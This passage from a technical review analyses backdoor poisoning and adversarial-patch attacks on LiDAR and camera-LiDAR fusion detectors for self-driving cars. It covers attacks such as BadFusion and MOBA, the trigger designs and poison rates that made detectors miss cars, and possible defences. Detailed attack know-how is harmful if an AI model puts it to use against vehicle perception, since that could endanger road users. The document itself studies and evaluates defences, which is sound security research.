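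Attacks that delete boxes leave the poisoned cars without annotations, so a program that compares labelled objects would skip them. The developer could instead run a detector trained on trusted data over the scans and look for confident detections without a matching label.

Parsons and Li also dismiss trigger reverse-engineering because Neural Cleanse assumes a small, bounded input space and one trigger per class. Xiang and colleagues had already shown that neither assumption is necessary for point clouds. Mirage itself optimises a cluster of points against a detector, and a defender could run a similar search on a suspect model.

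Interpreting the result of a trigger search would be harder than running the search. Xiang and colleagues' backdoor detection method compares each class with many others, but KITTI object detectors normally have only three classes, too few to fit a distribution. Large objects can also hide pedestrians from clean object detectors, so the search might find an effective "trigger" in any model. A clean object detector could serve as a control, but a developer who already had one might have little need for the suspect model.

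A more direct check would search the scans for Mirage's bright reflectors. Parsons and Li expect too many false alarms, because retroreflective signs produce equally bright returns throughout KITTI. This objection is weaker if the search covers only the points on labelled cars. Number plates and rear reflectors are also bright, but much smaller than a ball 2 m across.

Chan and colleagues included a runtime defence for image detectors, Detector Cleanse, in *BadDet*. A later method, TRACE, from *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, changes the background and foreground of an image and measures how much the confidence of each detected object varies. It relies on the observation that detections in poisoned images are unusually stable when the background changes, but less stable than those in clean images when the foreground changes. TRACE improved AUROC, the same measure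 as the AUC above, by 30% over earlier defences.

TRACE shows that this kind of test is possible even when the set of boxes varies. A LiDAR version could move an object's points into other scans at the same distance and angle, to keep the spacing of the returns realistic. It would also have to remove any points that the object should hide. A car that has disappeared from the detector's output would be harder to test, because the detector gives no confidence score for it.

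### Training on cars with roof objects

A developer may be able to weaken a backdoor without finding it. Zhang and colleagues added correctly labeled vehicles with various objects on their roofs to the training data. The attack success rate, meaning the share of vehicles with triggers that the detector missed, fell from 94% to 77%, and to 72% when all the added objects were boxes.

The added vehicles counteract the false annotations. Suppose the network cannot tell an ordinary roof object from the trigger, and its training data contain a correctly labelled vehicles with such objects and b with their boxes deleted. If p is its confidence that a vehicle is present, an ordinary cross-entropy loss is

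−a ln p − b ln(1 − p),

which is lowest when p = a/(a + b). With equal numbers, the confidence would settle at 50%, and with three correct examples for every poisoned one, it would settle at 75%.

The network can avoid this compromise if it learns to distinguish the trigger from the added objects by size, shape or position. That may be why the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time. It could also explain why boxes worked slightly better than a mixture, if they resembled the trigger more closely. However, the five-point gap might only be variation between training runs.

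The developer does not need to know which scans are poisoned, but must guess what kind of object the attacker will use. Roof luggage is an obvious choice. To cover Mirage's trigger, the developer would need correctly labelled examples of pedestrians and cyclists with large clusters of points around them, and the added points could make real people harder to detect.

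## Whether adding cameras limits these backdoors

A vehicle with cameras as well as LiDAR may still find a car that a backdoor has hidden from its LiDAR detector. Zhang and colleagues suggested combining sensors as a defence against their own roof-object attack, although they warned that an attacker could target the other sensors too. The case for fusion has three premises:

1. The trigger affects the data from only one sensor.
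2. The other sensor still records the object clearly enough to detect it.
3. The system acts on the other sensor's evidence.

Digital triggers such as SRBA's intensity shift satisfy the first premise because they don't change the camera image. Real objects used as triggers may not satisfy it, because a camera also records the cargo bag on the roof or the plate on the rear window, and a network trained on images of those objects could learn to respond to them.

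The second premise is weaker than it sounds, because cameras need light and a clear view and have to infer distance from appearance. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, list the published nuScenes scores of several networks trained with one sensor or both. These are the mAP scores for the three that have a camera-only version:

| Network | Camera only | LiDAR only | Both |
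|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-MIT | 33.3% | 57.6% | 66.4% |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 22.7% | 64.9% | 67.9% |
| UVTR | 36.2% | 60.9% | 65.4% |

The camera-only scores are low partly because of nuScenes' distance thresholds. A car that the camera network finds but places 5 m too far away counts as an error, even though the detection might still prevent a collision.

The third premise depends on how the system combines its sensors.

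### Joint networks and separate detectors

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, distinguishes early from late fusion. Early fusion combines low-level sensor data before detection, while late fusion runs a separate detector for each sensor and merges the results. Most networks in recent research combine learned features, which Cheng and colleagues also count as early fusion.

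For backdoors, the important difference is in the training. A joint network trains on both sensors at once and produces one set of boxes:

ŷ = f(x_LiDAR, x_camera).

With separate detectors, a fixed rule combines two sets of boxes:

ŷ = combine(f_L(x_LiDAR), f_C(x_camera)).

A typical rule projects each LiDAR box into the image and matches it to a camera box if the two overlap enough. The developer also has to decide what to do with a box that has no match, and how much the camera helps depends largely on that decision.

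Suppose a trigger makes the LiDAR detector miss 92% of cars, as Zhang and colleagues' roof ball did on KITTI, and the camera detector independently misses 5%. If the system accepts a detection from either sensor, it misses a car only when both detectors do:

0.92 × 0.05 = 0.046, or 4.6%.

If it requires both sensors to agree, it misses

1 − 0.08 × 0.95 = 0.924, or 92.4%,

which is slightly worse than using LiDAR alone. Accepting either detection has its own cost, because the system then inherits the false alarms of both detectors. It would also accept every false car that a backdoor like Mirage's produces.

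The system misses a car only when both detectors miss it, so its miss rate cannot exceed the camera detector's 5%, whether or not their errors are independent. This limit assumes that the camera detector's miss rate stays at 5% when the trigger is present. If that rate rose to 60%, the system would miss about 55% of triggered cars.

A camera detector that misses 5% of cars on average can also miss far more in some conditions. For example, it might miss 1% of cars by day and 33% at night, which averages 5% if an eighth of the driving is at night. The combined system would then miss about 30% of triggered cars after dark, and an attacker can choose to drive then.

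### Poisoned labels can affect both sensors

A joint network learns from the training labels how much weight to give each sensor when their readings conflict, and the attacker has falsified some of those labels.

Consider a simplified network that calculates the score

s = 3C + 3L − 2,

where C is 1 if the image shows a car and L is 1 if the point cloud does. A logistic function turns s into a confidence. With evidence from both sensors, s is 4 and the confidence is 98%. With the camera alone, s is 1 and the confidence is 73%, so the network would still report a car that left no LiDAR returns.

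Now suppose the attacker adds a trigger T to some training point clouds and deletes the cars' boxes from the labels, while the images still show the cars. To fit these labels, the network has to learn to override the camera evidence when the trigger is present, which it could do by adding a term −8T. On a triggered car, s is then 3 + 3 − 8 − 2 = −4, for a confidence of 2%. Cars without the trigger keep their normal score, so ordinary tests would not reveal the change.

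Separate detectors avoid this problem but may still train on the same annotations. If they do, Zhang and colleagues' settings, where two-thirds of the vehicles in 14% of the scans carry the trigger, would leave about 9% of the vehicles in the camera detector's training images without a box.

The effect would depend on whether the trigger appears in the images. If the attacker edited only the point clouds, the unlabelled cars would look like any others in the images, so the camera detector could not tell them apart. Its confidence in cars generally would settle at around 91%, still high enough to detect them. If the images showed a real bag on each unlabelled car, the camera detector could learn its own backdoor. Separate detectors therefore offer the most protection when their training labels come from separate sources.

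### BadFusion: getting an image trigger through the projection step

BadFusion reverses the earlier setup by putting the trigger, a sticker, in the camera image and leaving the LiDAR data clean. It therefore tests whether a joint network will use the clean LiDAR data when the image contains a trigger.

Chaturvedi and colleagues attacked networks that attach image features to LiDAR points. Such a network first calculates where each point would appear in the image. If X, Y and Z are the point's distances to the right of the camera, below it and in front of it, its pixel position is

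u = f · X/Z + c_u, v = f · Y/Z + c_v,

where f is the focal length in pixels and (c_u, c_v) is the centre of the image. An image network computes features for the whole picture, and each LiDAR point receives the features at its own pixel position.

According to Chaturvedi and colleagues, this step interferes with ordinary image triggers in two ways. LiDAR points are sparse, so most of the trigger's pixels have no point to carry their features. The points also fall in different places in every scan, so the network receives a different part of a patterned trigger each time.

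LiDAR points are sparse in the camera image. KITTI's colour camera has a focal length of about 720 pixels, so neighbouring returns from the upper lasers are about 2.2 pixels apart horizontally and 4.2 vertically. By this rough calculation, a trigger of 15 by 15 pixels would contain about 25 returns, which is close to the paper's own count of mostly between 25 and 35.

Two features help BadFusion's trigger survive. The attacker slides a window over the vehicle to find the spot with the most LiDAR points and puts the trigger there. The trigger is also a single solid colour, so every point that lands on it picks up much the same information.

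An attacker placing a sticker on a car does not have the victim's LiDAR data, so Chaturvedi and colleagues trained an image detector to predict the densest spot from a photograph. With the detector's predictions, the ASR on each network was at most two percentage points lower than with the real LiDAR data.

Most image pixels have no corresponding LiDAR point, but they can still affect the network's output because the network computes image features before sampling them, and each feature depends on an area of the image rather than one pixel. A trigger pixel between two LiDAR points can therefore affect the features that those points receive. Sparse projection should weaken a trigger, but it does not block it completely.

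### Results on three fusion networks

The tests used MVX-Net, Focals Conv-F and EPNet, with 15% of the KITTI training data poisoned. The attacker shrank the labelled boxes by 75% for cars with the trigger. For comparison, Chaturvedi and colleagues adapted three earlier image attacks to the same task, with triggers of the same size. Two of these, BadDet and UntarOD, came from research on image detectors, and the third, OptimizedTrigger, came from research on classifiers.

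| Network | Trigger | mAP without trigger | mAP with trigger | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVX-Net | OptimizedTrigger | 18.9% | 21.1% | 49.5% |
| | BadDet | 36.1% | 48.2% | 39.3% |
| | UntarOD | 65.0% | 37.6% | 46.7% |
| | BadFusion | 88.7% | 3.1% | 95.3% |
| Focals Conv-F | OptimizedTrigger | 94.7% | 95.0% | 5.5% |
| | BadDet | 96.4% | 94.6% | 6.9% |
| | UntarOD | 93.8% | 93.2% | 7.9% |
| | BadFusion | 95.1% | 28.0% | 90.5% |
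| EPNet | OptimizedTrigger | 95.4% | 6.9% | 95.5% |
| | BadDet | 94.5% | 93.8% | 5.9% |
| | UntarOD | 95.3% | 12.9% | 92.0% |
| | BadFusion | 95.7% | 8.3% | 92.4% |

Without poisoning, the three networks scored between 93.8% and 94.8% on clean data. (The paper's text gives BadFusion's ASR on EPNet as 94.3%, but in its table that figure belongs to the version with access to the LiDAR data.)

The results on Focals Conv-F are the best evidence that fusion can stop an image backdoor. All three ordinary triggers failed on it, with success rates of 5% to 8%, and accuracy hardly changed. But on EPNet, two of the same three triggers worked at least 92% of the time, and OptimizedTrigger did slightly better than BadFusion. The protection therefore depends on the network's design, and a developer cannot assume that every fusion network has it.

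On MVX-Net, the attacks with ordinary triggers mostly damaged the network, despite success rates of 39% to 49%. Chaturvedi and colleagues explain that the network learned to draw small boxes whether or not the trigger was present. With two of the three triggers, mAP was higher when the trigger was present. These were not usable backdoors, because a developer would notice a detector that scored 19% or 36% on clean data.

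The paper attributes EPNet's weakness to interpolation. A LiDAR point usually projects to a position between four neighbouring features, and EPNet averages them, giving nearer ones more weight. A trigger can therefore influence points that land beside it. Interpolation may be part of the explanation, but BadDet's trigger still failed on EPNet, and the experiment did not include a version of EPNet without interpolation.

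MVX-Net's image network may also have contributed to the failures there. Most of it was frozen, so training could not adapt that part to recognise a patterned trigger. The trigger would have to produce distinctive features without that adaptation, which a solid patch of colour might do more easily.

#### Which parts of the design matter

The solid colour helps but does not seem to be enough. An almost solid trigger, more like an emoji or a decal, lowered BadFusion's ASR on MVX-Net from 95.3% to 79.5%. When Chaturvedi and colleagues gave the three older attacks an almost solid trigger, their ASR was still only 37% to 45%, and the networks again did badly on clean data. This suggests that the trigger's position also matters.

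The choice of training samples had a large effect. In the main test, the number of LiDAR points on the trigger followed a roughly normal distribution across the poisoned samples. With a right-skewed distribution, the ASR on MVX-Net fell to 60.6% and mAP on clean data fell to 40.2%, similar to the failures of the ordinary triggers. If the researchers did not select samples for those attacks in the same way, some of BadFusion's advantage could come from better sample selection.

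A larger trigger was not always better either:

| Trigger in training | ASR, 15% poisoned | ASR, 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 pixels | 95.3% | 91.5% |
| 20 × 20 pixels | 62.4% | 84.0% |

Chaturvedi and colleagues argue that a larger trigger is a less consistent signal because the number of LiDAR points on it varies more. The figures fit that explanation, but they could also reflect large differences between training runs.

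Adding noise to the images, compressing them as JPEG files or regularising the network during training left the attack success rate between 93% and 95%. The failure of noise and compression is unsurprising, because a patch of solid colour has no fine detail for them to destroy.

#### From a patch in the image to a real sticker

All of these results come from edited KITTI images. The trigger in the main tests covers 15 by 15 pixels however far away the car is, so a real sticker would have to be larger on a more distant car to match it. At KITTI's original image resolution, the sticker would have to be 21 cm wide at 10 m, 42 cm at 20 m and 83 cm at 40 m.

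A real 21 cm sticker would instead shrink in the image, to about 7.5 pixels across at 20 m and 3.8 at 40 m. By the estimate above, it would contain about six LiDAR returns at 20 m and one or two at 40 m. The smallest trigger tested was 10 pixels across and had an ASR of 90%. A 21 cm sticker might therefore work at up to about 15 m, but the results do not cover longer distances.

The attack could also affect the wrong car. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that if two cars overlap in the image and the trigger lies in the shared area, the network may underestimate the neighbouring car's size or miss it too.

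Despite these limits, BadFusion is strong evidence against the third premise for joint networks. The point cloud showed a full-sized car, and LiDAR is normally the more informative sensor, but the networks responded to the sticker instead. The paper does not report how the sticker affects an unpoisoned model, but triggers of the same size barely changed Focals Conv-F's accuracy. A small patch alone is therefore unlikely to explain the failures.

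### MOBA: a LiDAR trigger with a clean image

The MOBA attack, which uses a plate on the car's rear window, is closer to the situation that fusion is supposed to handle. Chaturvedi and colleagues trained MVX-Net on scans with the simulated plate but images without it, so the network learned to associate the LiDAR trigger with a false label while the image showed a normal car. In the field tests, the camera also recorded the real plate, but no training image had included it.

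The table compares the attack success rates on MVX-Net with those on VoxelNet, which uses only LiDAR.

| Goal | VoxelNet | MVX-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink the box, 5% poisoned | 70% | 65% |
| Shrink the box, 10% poisoned | 90% | 69% |
| Shrink the box, 15% poisoned | 93.87% | 95.91% |
| Make the car disappear | 95.33% | 58.33% |

At the highest poison rate, adding the camera did not protect against the shrinking attack. The disappearance attack's success rate was 37 percentage points lower on the fusion network. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap. If 58.33% represents 28 of 48 cases, for example, its 95% confidence interval is about 44% to 71%.

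One possible reason is that a camera is better at showing that a car is present than at measuring its size. A backdoor that shrinks the box only has to change measurements that come mainly from LiDAR, while one that removes the car also has to override an image that clearly shows it. The result at a 10% poison rate also fits the idea that a clean image makes a LiDAR backdoor harder to learn, but with so few test cases, the 21-point difference could have other causes.

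The comparison does not show how much of the gap is due to the camera. MVX-Net extends VoxelNet's design, but the tested versions may differ in more than the added images, and each result appears to come from one training run. MVX-Net is also not generally resistant to disappearance attacks, since BadFusion's sticker succeeded against it about 90% to 95% of the time by moving boxes instead of deleting them.

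A fairer test would train MVX-Net several times on the same poisoned data, with and without its image input. The researchers could also give the trained network a triggered scan with a blank image. If it missed the car more often than with the real image, the camera must have been helping it detect the car.

The 58% is harder to interpret because the paper also reports that the disappearance attack reduced MVX-Net's mAP on triggered data by 99.77%. If the network had still drawn correct boxes around the other 42% of cars, a substantial part of the score should have remained, so most of the surviving boxes were probably in the wrong place, the wrong size or very low in confidence. The camera may have preserved some sign of a car in the output but not a usable detection. A badly placed box could still make a following vehicle slow down, but the experiment did not test this.

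Chaturvedi and colleagues also report an attack success rate of 63% for BadFusion on MVX-Net, compared with 95% in the original paper, but they adapted the attack to use a LiDAR trigger like MOBA's.

### Attacks on fusion networks without a backdoor

Adversarial attacks on clean networks provide related evidence, because they show how far one sensor can influence the output even with correct training labels. Cheng and colleagues explain the basic weakness with a small example. If a network combines image features a and LiDAR features b with weights w, a fused feature is

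c = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃b₁ + w₄b₂ + w₅b₃.

Changing a₁ by Δ changes c by w₁Δ, regardless of the LiDAR data. Clean LiDAR features can outweigh this change but do not cancel it.

Cheng and colleagues designed printed patches to attack six fusion networks and left the LiDAR data unchanged. One patch, 1 m square, went on the back of a vehicle. Another, 2 m by 2.5 m, lay on the road 7 m ahead of the camera and was meant to hide everything nearby. The team inserted both digitally into nuScenes images.

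| Network | Vehicle's score without and with patch on it | mAP without and with patch on road |
|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.655, 0.070 | 0.758, 0.759 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.658, 0.110 | 0.807, 0.808 |
| UVTR | 0.894, 0.189 | 0.850, 0.862 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.734, 0.177 | 0.724, 0.716 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.714, 0.219 | 0.886, 0.553 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.712, 0.168 | 0.824, 0.353 |

The patch on the vehicle lowered its average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156, below the study's threshold of 0.3 for a valid detection, which shows that a camera attack can overcome clean LiDAR evidence. How reliably one patch would work on other cars is unclear from this test, because it covered only one target vehicle and the researchers designed the patch on the first half of the same recording.

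In a partly physical test, they photographed real pedestrians with a printed patch and replaced the originals in 30 nuScenes frames with these photographs. The pedestrians' average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217, again with unchanged LiDAR data.

The road patch affected only the two BEVFusion networks. These convert the camera and LiDAR features into a shared bird's-eye-view grid before detecting objects, so a disturbance in one part of the image can apparently spread. *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (2023) also found BEVFusion more sensitive than TransFusion to changes in the image, but less sensitive to changes in the point cloud. TransFusion uses only LiDAR features in its early stages, while BEVFusion uses both sensors to propose objects.

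A LiDAR trigger might therefore harm BEVFusion less than TransFusion, because BEVFusion could still propose a car from camera features when the LiDAR features no longer indicated one. This is only a prediction, since poisoned labels could train either network to ignore the camera.

Fusion reduces the effect of some attacks. In the same robustness study, one type of image noise lowered the nuScenes detection score by 10.0 points for BEVFusion and 30.6 for the camera-only network BEVFormer. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) found that fusion also helped against simple laser spoofing, because the false LiDAR points did not match anything in the image. However, the paper's "frustum attack" defeated fusion by keeping the false points consistent with the camera data.

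Adding a camera may not expose a backdoor that changes an object instead of hiding it. If a detector reports a pedestrian as a car, or places a car too near along the same line of sight, the camera image still shows an object there. A system that uses the camera only to check that an object is present might accept the wrong class or distance.

#### Attacks on both sensors

Attackers can also target both sensors at once. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) presents a 3D-printed object designed to evade detection by both. In simulation, it made one industry-grade driving system crash every time. The first premise can therefore fail even without poisoned data.

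In *Probing Vulnerabilities of Vision-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Yang, Wang and colleagues attacked camera-LiDAR perception in the CARLA simulator with a patch on the back of each vehicle and a specially shaped object on top. Attacking only the camera left the fusion network DAL with an mAP of 0.20 for cars and 0.13 for pedestrians. Attacking both sensors reduced both scores to zero. The study doesn't report DAL's scores without an attack, so it is unclear whether the camera attack alone lowered them much.

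Khan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated the opposite failure by inserting matching false objects into the image and the point cloud. Agreement between sensors therefore does not prove that an object is real, although this attack adds objects rather than hiding them.

A backdoor trigger that both sensors record might be simpler to build than these specially shaped objects, because the poisoned data would already have taught the network to respond to it. Research has started to explore such triggers with other sensors. *Object-Level Backdoor Attacks in RGB-T Semantic Segmentation with Cross-Modality Trigger Optimization* (2025) attacks networks that combine colour and thermal images to label every pixel in a scene.

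### Fusion systems that still need testing

No published study appears to have tested backdoors on a recent bird's-eye-view fusion network such as BEVFusion. Parsons and Li compare the known backdoor attacks on LiDAR detectors, and only BadFusion and MOBA involve cameras. Both used KITTI and networks that attach image features to individual LiDAR points. Khan and colleagues also found that few studies of perception attacks of any kind examine the fusion step.

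These results may not carry over to bird's-eye-view networks, which can place image features on the grid even where there is no LiDAR point. They may therefore lack the sparse projection that weakened ordinary triggers on Focals Conv-F. An image backdoor could then be easier to plant, while camera features might do more to counteract a LiDAR backdoor. It would be useful to test this by poisoning the data from each sensor separately and then both together, using the same labels and an unpoisoned control.

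No one seems to have run backdoor tests on separately trained detectors either, although the calculation above suggests that these detectors could offer the most protection. Such a test would have to include the rule for combining boxes, since the miss rate in the example was 4.6% when either detection was accepted and 92.4% when both had to agree. It should also compare camera detectors trained on the poisoned annotations with ones trained on independent labels.

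Disagreement between the detectors could serve as a warning. In the example, the camera would find the car and the LiDAR detector would miss it for 87% of triggered cars. If the LiDAR detector normally missed 10% of cars, the same disagreement would occur for only 9.5% of cars without the trigger. Cheng and colleagues point out that such a warning does not show which sensor to trust. A vehicle could slow down for a possible car ahead before settling that question, but it would also slow down for some of the camera's false alarms.
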